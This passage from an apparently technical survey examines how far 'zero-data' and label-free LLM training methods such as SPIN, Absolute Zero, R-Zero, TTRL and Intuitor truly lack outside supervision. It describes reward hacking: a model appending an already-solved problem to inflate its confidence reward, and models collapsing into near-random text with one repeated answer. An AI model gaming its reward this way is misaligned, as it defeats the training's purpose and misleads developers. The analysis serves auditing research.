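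All versions need the same number of training steps, and the auditor should compare them at several points, with thinking on and off. In Qiu and Agarwal's experiment, students whose teachers had the solution were ahead by 1.0–1.9 points at every size after 20 steps but behind by step 100. With thinking on in the final test, the smallest student scored 2.6 points higher when its teacher had the solution. An audit that used only one of these measurements could have reached the opposite conclusion.

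## Checking self-play for what the rules, the executor and the seed data supply

In self-play, the model competes with a copy of itself or writes its own problems, so there may be no answer key to remove or shuffle. An auditor has to find out what decides each contest and who supplied it.

Researchers took the idea of self-play from board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned Go from databases of games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play (*Learning to Play*, 2026). AlphaZero extended this to chess and shogi (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish, so search speed does not explain its strength.

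AlphaZero used no human games, but its programmers gave it the rules. The rules define the legal moves, so the program can simulate play before choosing a move, and they determine who won. The result is easy to compute and never wrong. It is also a supervision signal, since reversing it would train the program to lose.

Chess also suits self-play better than language does, because its rules determine what to practise and winning the practice games is the skill people want. A language model needs something else to choose its problems and judge its answers, and practice on those problems may not make it better at others.

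### SPIN and the authors of the winning answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which needs prompts that already have answers. In each round, a frozen copy of the model answers the prompts. Training then makes the existing answers more probable relative to the copy's answers, using a loss much like DPO's, and a copy of the trained model generates the answers for the next round. Training always treats the existing answer as better, and no step checks whether it is. Once the model writes just like the existing answers, it has nothing left to learn, so those answers limit how good it can become.

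SPIN took its prompts and reference answers from UltraChat200k, a collection of conversations in which ChatGPT wrote both sides. It therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer ChatGPT's answers to the model's own, which is close to distillation.

The starting model, zephyr-7b-sft-full, had already trained on UltraChat200k once, so SPIN's gains came from reusing old data. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard tests, one round of SPIN roughly matched DPO training on 62,000 new examples, and a second round beat it on most of the tests. It is fair to say that SPIN improved the model without new data, but it still relied on the outside answers in UltraChat200k.

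### Absolute Zero and the Python executor

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did away with the dataset. One model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As solver, the model sees part of this and has to supply the rest. Suppose the program reverses a word, the input is "stone" and the output is "enots". There are three kinds of task:

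- In *deduction*, the solver predicts the output from the program and the input.
- In *abduction*, it finds an input that produces the output. Any input that works is correct.
- In *induction*, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program. Python tests the program on further examples.

The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that it is zero when the attempts all succeed or all fail. If the solver gets a task right once in eight tries, the proposer's reward is 0.875.

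Python computes the correct outputs and checks the solver's answers. It also rejects programs that crash, import forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. The other outside inputs are small. People wrote the prompts describing the three kinds of task, chose the forbidden packages and supplied one seed program, which returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues say the loop can start without the seed.

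Absolute Zero's main score is the average of a coding score from three benchmarks and a mathematics score from six. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8 to 46.8 and its coding variant, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, from 40.2 to 50.4. The abstract reports that the method outperforms models trained on tens of thousands of human-curated examples, but this lead depends on starting from the coding variant. The best of those models scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems. The human-data model started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, from which Absolute Zero reached only 46.8.

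Some of the benchmarks are also weak evidence. On AIME 2024, the coding variant's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% is four more problems out of 30. Qwen2.5 models had also partly memorised MATH-500, another of the six benchmarks.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for tasks without training it to propose them. The plain model still reached 45.4. Practice on tasks that Python had checked was thus enough for 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained, and learning to set better tasks added 1.4.

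### Testing the released models again

Qi and colleagues later ran the two released 7B models on other benchmarks. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | GSM8K | Hardest MATH problems | TabMWP (problems with tables) | Knights and Knaves (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 49.7% | 91.9% | 18.1% |
| Absolute Zero, plain start | 84.0% | 32.8% | 68.8% | 5.1% |
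| Absolute Zero, coding start | 83.4% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 8.5% |

The plain Absolute Zero model matched the Instruct model in the original evaluation, scoring 46.8 to 46.7, but not on these four tests. However, the Absolute Zero models started from base models, while the Instruct model was trained with outside examples and judgements. Qi and colleagues did not test the base models without Absolute Zero training, so their table does not show how much that training improved them. They acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

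The same caution applies to their own closed-loop method, which beat both Absolute Zero models on all four tests. It started from the Instruct model and changed that model's scores by less than 2 points on each test, so the Instruct model already had almost all of that lead before training.

### Whether an executor counts as outside help

Defenders of Absolute Zero can argue that an executor barely counts as outside help because it is cheap and available to any programmer. This argument is strong in programming, where a laboratory that runs out of labelled problems can still find more programs to execute.

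The reply supports the wording "trained without human-written problems or answers, on tasks that the model set and Python checked". The correct outputs came from Python, and the model could not have produced them reliably by itself, so the reply does not support the comparison with AlphaZero in the paper's introduction. Zhao and colleagues write there that their approach "requires no human supervision and learns entirely through self-interaction". Elsewhere they describe the setup more accurately as self-play "aided by some environment".

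They suggest extending the method to other environments, including the web, formal mathematics and the physical world. Each would be a new outside source of feedback, with its own errors and delays. A proof checker is almost as dependable as Python, while a web page can be wrong and a laboratory experiment can take months.

### R-Zero and the majority vote

*R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), also removed the executor. This is a different group from the one behind the GSM8K experiment. R-Zero starts with two copies of a base model, a Challenger and a Solver. It trains them in turn, freezing one while the other learns, as described in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026).

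The Challenger writes a question, the Solver answers it several times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If p is the share of answers that agree with the pseudo-label, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − ½|,

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The Solver then trains on questions of middling difficulty and earns a reward for matching the pseudo-label.

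In R-Zero, people supply the base model, the prompts and the settings, but no answers. Its claim to be a "fully autonomous framework" is therefore much closer to the truth for its training signal than the same claim would be for SPIN's. The R-Zero abstract reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the project's website lists a general-reasoning gain of 3.81 points after three rounds.

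The weakness is that the Challenger's reward favours questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, and the most common answer to those questions, which becomes the pseudo-label, is less likely to be right. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) measured this effect in a similar loop, not in R-Zero itself. In each round, the researchers took 200 of the Challenger's questions, had the Solver answer each one 12 times, and compared the most common answer with one that people had verified. The share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth.

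The questions got harder from round to round, which explains part of this fall. But a Solver trained with a record of its past errors got 72% on the same fifth-round questions, so the training mattered too. The first Solver's average mathematics score peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh. Whether training on majority votes makes a model better or worse depends on how its errors are distributed.

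Two later papers report opposite side effects from R-Zero. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 43.1% to 37.6%. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 46.4% to 50.5% on the same measure. The model's scores before R-Zero training differ by 3.3 points between the papers, and the training setups also differed.

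### SPICE and the document corpus

*SPICE* (2025) gives a Challenger a document from a large corpus. The Challenger writes a question and takes the answer from the document, and a Reasoner has to answer without seeing the document. The document is privileged information that supplies both the question's subject and the answer key.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Challenger's reward, which depends on how much the Reasoner's results vary and is highest at a variance of 0.25. For answers marked right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share marked right, so it reaches 0.25 when half are right. SPICE and R-Zero therefore aim for similar difficulty, but SPICE marks the answers against a text and R-Zero against the Solver's own vote.

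The SPICE paper accurately presents its use of a document corpus as a move away from closed-loop self-play. It also says the model improves "without explicit human supervision", a claim that depends heavily on the word "explicit", because people wrote many of the documents. A description such as "trained on questions and answers that the model extracted from a document corpus" would tell readers where the information came from. An auditor would also want to search the corpus for the test questions.

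Yu and colleagues compare three of these methods on the same two starting models. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning.

| Training | What settles an answer | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | Source document | 51.4 | 55.4 |
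| General-Reasoner | 232,000 labelled web questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

SPICE gained the most of the three self-play methods, which fits the idea that documents add information the model lacks. The ranking is tentative because Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but took the Absolute Zero and SPICE scores from the SPICE paper. They also tested R-Few, a version of R-Zero that uses about 11,600 (5%) of the labelled web questions. It reached 50.7 with the smaller model and 56.7 with the larger, so a modest number of labels helped.

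Some of the gains may come from how researchers measure the starting model. In this comparison, R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's GSM8K score from 72.6% to 90.6%. In the experiments by Chu and colleagues, R-Zero raised the same model's score from 87.0% to 92.3%. The final scores are close, but the first gain is 18 points and the second is about 5. A base model can lose points because of the prompt or the answer format, and self-play can recover those points without improving the model's reasoning.

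*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines documents with an executor. One model writes whole training environments as Python programs, including the code that computes the reward, and then learns to act in them. The executor can run this code, but as with self-written tests, that does not guarantee that the code rewards the right behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that giving the model documents to work from was critical to success, and they argue that self-play without documents cannot produce challenges beyond the model's own knowledge.

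### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" usually means that nobody gave the training loop a set of problems. It doesn't specify what judges the answers, what the prompts contain or what the starting models had already learned. For example, *LongZero* (2026) lists both Absolute Zero and R-Zero as methods that learn from verified tasks, although Absolute Zero verifies answers with Python and R-Zero uses the model's own votes.

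Some papers use such labels even more loosely. The title of *Socratic-Zero* (2025) calls its method "data-free", but the first line of its algorithm requires an initial set of problems and a fixed teacher model.

G-Zero, from R-Zero's lead author and others, aims at open-ended requests such as writing and advice, where majority voting doesn't work. A Proposer writes a request and a hint. A Generator answers once without the hint and once with it, and DPO training then teaches it to prefer the hinted answer. The Proposer's reward, called Hint-δ, is the average over the tokens of the unhinted answer of

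log-probability without the hint − log-probability with the hint.

A large value means that the hint would have changed the answer a lot, but not necessarily for the better. For example, the hint "answer in French" would score highly because it would make an English answer very improbable. The method limits this problem by penalising long hints and training only on the half of the pairs with the lower values, but no step checks that the hinted answer is better. The paper's mathematical guarantee also depends on wrong preferences being rare among the pairs it keeps.

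G-Zero uses no judge in training, so its training signal does come from the models. Its main outside input is the Proposer's prompt. In it, people listed task types, asked for mathematics or logic in at most about one request in six, and included two complete examples of a request with a hint. These examples show the model what helpful guidance looks like, so they carry a little information about quality.

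The abstract gives no scores, but the introduction highlights gains of 5.21 points on AIME 2025 and 3.74 on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational answers, each from a different model. Qwen3-8B-Base gained the 5.21 points on AIME but lost about half a point on AlpacaEval, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained the 3.74 points on AlpacaEval and only 0.2 on AIME. Averaged over all seven reported measures, four of which come from IFEval, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama.

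The G-Zero paper also compares four ways of filtering the training pairs, using the same benchmarks as the main results. After one round, the average gain on the Qwen model ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 points, and the filter the researchers adopted produced the largest gain. They give independent reasons for their choice, but the test scores may have influenced it. Any such effect is probably small, since keeping all the pairs would still have gained 0.7 points.

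J-Zero adds a Judge that scores the Solver's answers, rewarding the Solver for high scores and the Challenger for low ones. Chu and colleagues write that the system improves "without external data or human feedback". But the Judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model whose developers trained it on preferences curated by people and AI systems. The Challenger's prompt is also adapted from G-Zero's and includes two worked examples. Chu and colleagues identify the Judge and list its off-the-shelf start among the limitations.

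Chu and colleagues then train the Judge on pairs of answers from the loop. In some pairs, they label the Solver's answer as better than the Challenger's. In others, they label an answer assembled from solved subtasks as better than one written in a single pass. They checked these labels with Claude Opus 4.8, which they did not use in training. It agreed with the labels favoring the Solver 87.9% of the time at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with the labels favoring assembled answers only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong at first. That agreement rose to 70–80% in later rounds.

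Freezing the Judge shows how far the outside model could take the system by itself. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Version | 11 benchmarks with checkable answers | 3 open-ended benchmarks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.9 | 9.6 | 27.2 |
| J-Zero, frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | 34.5 |
| J-Zero, trained Judge | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |

With the Judge frozen, the model achieved about 70% of the full gain. Training the Judge added 3 points, which is good evidence that the new part of the method helps. But the paper's headline leads of 4.2 points on checkable benchmarks and 8.0 on open-ended ones are over methods that had no outside reward model. On the checkable benchmarks, the version with the frozen Judge already scored above R-Zero's 49.6. An accurate summary would be "trained on its own requests, using a reward model that others had built from preference data".

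Chu and colleagues also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training each method. This probably made little difference to J-Zero's result with the 4B model, whose scores were still rising at the tenth and last round. But it helped R-Zero and G-Zero, whose scores peaked at the second round and then declined.

The starting models are the largest input that "zero data" leaves out. Qwen3's developers used earlier Qwen models to generate textbooks, questions with answers, and code for its pretraining, so a "base" model may already have been trained on much material like the tasks in these loops. Smaller gains on Llama models suggest that this matters. Absolute Zero added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-7B-Coder but 3.2 to Llama 3.1 8B. J-Zero added 10.3 to Qwen3-4B-Base but 1.1 to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, although that model's earlier instruction tuning may have left it less to gain.

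## Checking rewards that use no labels

R-Zero's Solver earns a reward when its answer matches its own majority vote. The same reward also works without self-play, on questions written by people, as long as training never uses the answer key. Such methods fit the strict definition of a closed loop, but an auditor who finds no answer key still has to examine the starting model and the test. In 2025, researchers found that some models improve almost as much when the rewards are random, even though random rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

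### Rewarding agreement

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then trains the model on 32 of the solutions. It compares each solution's reward with the average for the same question, then makes solutions above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

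Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question whose correct answer is 12. The table shows three possible votes.

| Eight answers | Answers that earn 1 | Rewards that match the answer key's |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 10, 15, 9 | The five 12s | 8 of 8 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 12, 12, 12, 15 | The four 10s | 1 of 8 |
| 10, 10, 15, 9, 7, 20, 31, 4 | The two 10s | 6 of 8 |

When the correct answer, 12, wins the vote, the average reward is 0.625. The reward for each 12 is 0.375 above that average and the reward for every other answer is 0.625 below it, so training has the same effect as it would with the answer key. When 10 wins by four votes to three, training makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

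In the last row the pseudo-label is wrong, but six wrong answers still correctly get a reward of zero. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit" and use it to explain why TTRL works on hard questions. On the AIME 2024 competition, the vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was initially right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The 92% makes the rewards look better than they are. An answer key would have given all eight answers in the last row a zero, so GRPO would have had no difference in rewards to learn from and the model would not have changed. The vote instead gives its only positive rewards to a wrong answer, which moves the model towards that answer. The share of positive rewards that go to correct answers would be a more useful figure.

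When a majority vote sets the reward, a wrong answer that wins one vote can win the next by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this cycle and tries to break it by checking answers with an outside tool, which then belongs in an inventory of supervision sources. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that voting reduces dozens of solutions to one answer and discards every minority solution, even though the correct answer to a hard question is often not the most common one.

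### Rewarding confidence

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoid this with a method called Intuitor. (They are not the group behind Absolute Zero.) Their reward is *self-certainty*, the average over all tokens in a solution of

KL( equal probability for every token ‖ model's probabilities for the next token ).

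This score is zero when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities become more uneven. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. The score is the same whichever token gets the 97%, so it doesn't depend on which token is right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH training set and compared four versions of the model. LiveCodeBench tests programming, which was not part of the training.

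| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

In mathematics, training with the vote as the reward scored almost the same as training with the answer key, and self-certainty came close. Self-certainty scored much higher on programming, but that lead depended on how strongly training penalised drift from the starting model. With three other penalty settings, its LiveCodeBench score was between 8.1% and 13.0%.

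A model can also learn to inflate its confidence. When a frozen copy of the starting model scored the outputs, the model in training learned within about 100 updates to append a second problem that it had already solved. Its self-certainty rose and its accuracy collapsed. Zhao, Kang and colleagues prevented this by scoring with the current model. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) still questions whether average self-certainty can sustain improvement, and proposes using it more selectively.

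### Sharpening what the model already favours

He et al. call rewards like TTRL's *ensemble-based* and rewards like Intuitor's *certainty-based*. They argue that both sharpen the starting model's preferences.

Their analysis of voting shows how. If training found the best possible model for a fixed vote, then

new odds of the majority answer = e^(1/β) × old odds,

where β is the strength of the penalty for drift. An answer that gets five of eight samples has odds of 5 to 3. If e^(1/β) were 2, its share would rise from 62.5% to 77%, then to 87% after another round. A real update moves only part of the way.

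Their theorem shows that if the most common answer stays the most common, and every update makes it more likely, the model's probability of giving that answer approaches 1, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy a lot. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time on 70 problems and 20% of the time on another 30, where a wrong answer is more common. Its average accuracy is 48%. After complete sharpening, it always solves the 70 problems and no longer solves any of the 30, so its accuracy is 70%. The starting model would have reached the same score with majority voting. Training helps when the answers a model favours are mostly right, which depends on what it learned before the loop began.

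He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a confidence reward on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only raised the model's confidence in the answer it initially favored, whether right or wrong. The favored answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

However, TTRL exceeded the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote, so the account of single problems, which treats that accuracy as a limit, is incomplete. On AMC, another mathematics competition, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above its initial voting accuracy. One reason is that training on one problem changes the model's answers to others. He et al. trained a model separately on six problems where the highest-reward answer was usually wrong. Training reinforced those errors, but the model also learned to solve two problems it had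 not trained on.

### Early gains and later collapse

To test longer training, He and colleagues trained the same small model on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training with the answer key on three competition benchmarks. Later, accuracy fell while the rewards kept rising. They tried five intrinsic rewards and tuned four settings, but nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

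The rewards failed in different ways. With voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. Rewarding the total probability of a solution produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token produced repetition, because repeated text is easy for a model to predict.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this collapse in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its accuracy on the DAPO problems peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed. The model ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. The researchers suggest using a small labelled validation set to decide when to stop training, but the method would then rely on labels to choose the checkpoint.

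Whether training collapses depends strongly on the number of training problems. He et al. ran 600 steps on sets of different sizes and saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. In another test, they picked 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong. Accuracy on two competition benchmarks still improved, so correct pseudo-labels can't explain the gain.

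### How problems affect one another

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. In his mathematical model, every problem has two possible answers, and the model in training leans towards one of them. Each of the N problems has its own parameter, and all of them share one more, which could represent a preference for a particular number or format. On average, an update changes the lean on one problem in proportion to

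(push from its own vote) ÷ N + λ² × (average push from all the votes),

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter's influence. With three samples per vote, the push is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of one of the answers. It is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it.

If half of the problems favor each answer, their average push on the shared parameter is zero. Random variation soon gives one answer a small lead, and the shared parameter amplifies that lead while the problems are still undecided, with p between about 21% and 79%. Once the model is confident in its separate answers, the shared push is less able to change them. Adding problems delays that confidence because each problem's own push is divided by N, so the shared preference has more time to take over. Above a critical number of problems, they all end with the same answer.

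In simulations, the critical number ranged from 60 to 8,740, depending on the shared influence and the model's initial confidence. Ding then trained a small neural network to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network often collapsed, and did so more often when it was given more training problems. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed, and restoring that direction brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a small network, but its predictive power is weaker. Measurements taken before training predicted the more likely outcome in 71% of cases and underestimated how often the network collapsed.

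Collapse can also be hard to detect. When Ding rewarded the network for keeping its two answers balanced, the network stopped giving the same answer to every input, but its accuracy still fell to chance.

### What the time to collapse measures

He et al. use the timing of this failure as a measurement. The *Model Collapse Step* is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the voted rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training on labelled answers. The step predicted this gain better than pass@k did, and measuring it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running the labelled training.

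This measurement is defined as agreement with the true rewards, so it needs ground-truth labels, although the paper says it doesn't. Watching for identical answers instead would need no labels, but it would miss failures like the balanced one in Ding's network.

You also can't tell much from a late collapse about where a model's good judgement came from. In one experiment, more than 80% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's rewards stayed correct throughout, while the share for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero by step 200. DeepSeek had trained the first model on solutions from its much larger R1 model, so the loop was sharpening what the model had already learned from a teacher, even though the loop itself used none.

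### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If training mostly amplifies existing preferences, the reward may not need to be informative at all. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including random ones. These are the gains on MATH-500 that Shao and colleagues reported:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
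| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the majority vote | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Using the expected format | 13.8 |

The vote raised the score by 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than the random reward did. Without that comparison, a reader would credit the vote with the whole gain. Subtracting one gain from the other is a rough measure, because gains from different causes don't necessarily add up, but it shows that little of the improvement required information about the answers. In other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, these uninformative rewards often produced no gain.

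Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. Wu and colleagues work through an example with limits of 80% and 120% of a token's old probability. Random rewards raise and lower a token's probability equally often, but clipping blocks updates that would move it further past a limit. A probability that has crossed a limit therefore tends to move back. If it starts at 50%, it can cross either limit, at 40% or 60%, and the two corrections roughly cancel. If it starts at 85%, it can't reach the upper limit of 102%, so only the upward correction remains, and tokens that were already likely become more likely.

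The two groups disagree about what this amplifies. Shao and colleagues point to *code reasoning*, in which the model writes a program as part of its solution without running it. The share of solutions that included such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Wu and colleagues point to memorised answers. Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 41.2% of the problems correctly.

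When Wu and colleagues tested the rewards on newly generated arithmetic, random rewards brought no reliable gain, while correct ones raised the model's average score above the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out general mathematical strength as the cause. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the new test changed more than the risk of memorisation. Long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, unlike the MATH-500 reward.

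There is also evidence that random rewards can raise accuracy even when the training text contains no problems whose answers a model could recall. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained an early version of OLMo 2 on random tokens with random rewards. When the prompts kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, so the effect is not limited to the Qwen family.

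Gupta and Joshi describe a third view, that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and strong models gain for other reasons. They consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. The explanations are partly compatible, since training could amplify a memorised answer, a habit of writing code and a familiar format at once. Gupta and Joshi also note that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen2.5 models came out, which is one sign that memorisation plays a part.

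Some of the apparent gain also comes from underestimating the starting model, as may have happened with R-Zero. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower when the prompt used the official chat format. Much of the improvement from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the starting model when the starting model's prompt includes a few worked examples, which are easy to add.

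TTRL's results may show the same problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on them was 71.2%. The model had probably been failing to finish or stop properly on problems it could solve.

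### Practising on the test questions

As published, TTRL trains a model on the same questions later used to test it. For AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the 30 competition questions for 80 passes, and its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, or from about 4 correct answers to 12. Zuo and colleagues state openly that they train on the test questions, and "test-time" in the method's name refers to this.

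The model trains on the test questions but not on their answers. If someone replaced the answer key with wrong answers, the votes and the training updates would stay the same, provided that nobody had used test scores to choose the settings. Someone with a batch of unsolved questions could also use the method in practice, by letting a model practise on them before answering. But the resulting score measures accuracy on questions the model has practised on, so a table that compares it with ordinary benchmark scores, which measure accuracy on new questions, is misleading unless it states the difference.

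Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark and tested it on others, where it also improved. This is evidence that the model wasn't just repeating the answers it had practised. It doesn't rule out that the model had already memorised answers to the benchmarks, because they were all public before its release.

A model may have memorised the answers to questions it is given without labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could partly recite MATH-500, and it also completed 42% of the AMC problems and 20% of the AIME 2024 problems word for word. If it also memorised the published answers, its votes partly come from the official answer key, through the pretraining data. TTRL would still have received no labels, but the claim that the model worked out its own labels would be wrong for those problems.

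Zuo and colleagues also compare TTRL with training on the test questions and their correct answers. They found similar results for both on MATH-500 and present this as evidence that voting can approach supervised learning. The evidence is weak for this model and benchmark, because Shao and colleagues found that random rewards achieved almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B are more persuasive. TTRL raised its MATH-500 score from 48.6% to 63.7%. This model showed little sign of having memorised the problems, and Wu and colleagues found that random rewards either had little effect on it or made it worse. The votes therefore probably contributed useful information, though the gain was less than half the 36.7 points TTRL added to Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

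### Controls for a label-free reward

An auditor can repeat the training with random rewards. The simplest version gives each solution a 1 or a 0 by coin toss. As with verdicts from an answer key, a better control is to shuffle the voted rewards, or the confidence scores, among solutions to the same question. The gain over this control is the part that depends on which solutions earned the reward. It also helps to train with a reward for format alone, and to score the starting model fairly by using several prompts and a generous length limit.

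The control has to use the same model and settings as the method. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with random rewards, performance fell sharply, which supports their claim that self-certainty carries information. Using the random-reward result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the control would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Repeating the experiment with a second model family guards against results that depend on one model's quirks or memorized data. OLMo 2 is a good choice because its training data is public, so an auditor can search it for the test problems. With Intuitor, an OLMo 2 model rose from 30.2% to 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 37.4% when training used the answer key. A failure in the second family is harder to interpret. Intuitor did not raise Llama-3.2-3B-Base from near zero, probably because that model had not learned the chat format and so couldn't produce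 usable answers for training to reinforce.

The test problems should also be newer than the starting model's training data, not just recent when the paper appeared. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, too late to be in Qwen2.5's training data, but Qwen3 came out two months later and its training data could include the problems. Wu and colleagues report signs of memorisation in Qwen3 similar to those in Qwen2.5. A single competition has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so an auditor needs several competitions or freshly generated problems to detect a gain of a few points. For TTRL, it is better to have two sets of new problems, one for practice and one for the test.

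## Checking model judges and stronger teachers

Majority votes don't work for essays, advice and most conversation, so developers often have a language model judge the answers and train on its verdicts, which they call AI feedback. An auditor needs to know which model is judging, because a judge stronger than the model in training can add knowledge that the model lacks. If the model judges its own answers, it may add nothing new, and training can then make its answers more convincing without making them more correct.

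### A critic stronger than the teacher

Training with AI feedback usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on answers from a teacher model. A critic model then picks the better answer from each pair, and preference training teaches the model to favor those picks. In early open models, preference training brought large gains, which developers credited to the feedback.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that the teacher was often GPT-3.5 while the critic was the stronger GPT-4. They trained several open base models on the same prompts in three ways:

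- fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all of the prompts
- fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest
- fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all of the prompts, with no feedback stage

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Feedback beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers, sometimes by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did as well as feedback or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and gave the feedback, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in GPT-4's place.

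Most of the apparent benefit of feedback therefore came from using a better model than the one that wrote the demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues limit this conclusion to AI feedback. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so human preferences may add something that human demonstrations lack. They also expect AI feedback to work better when the student's attempts include some excellent answers for the critic to pick.

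### Preferences from weaker models

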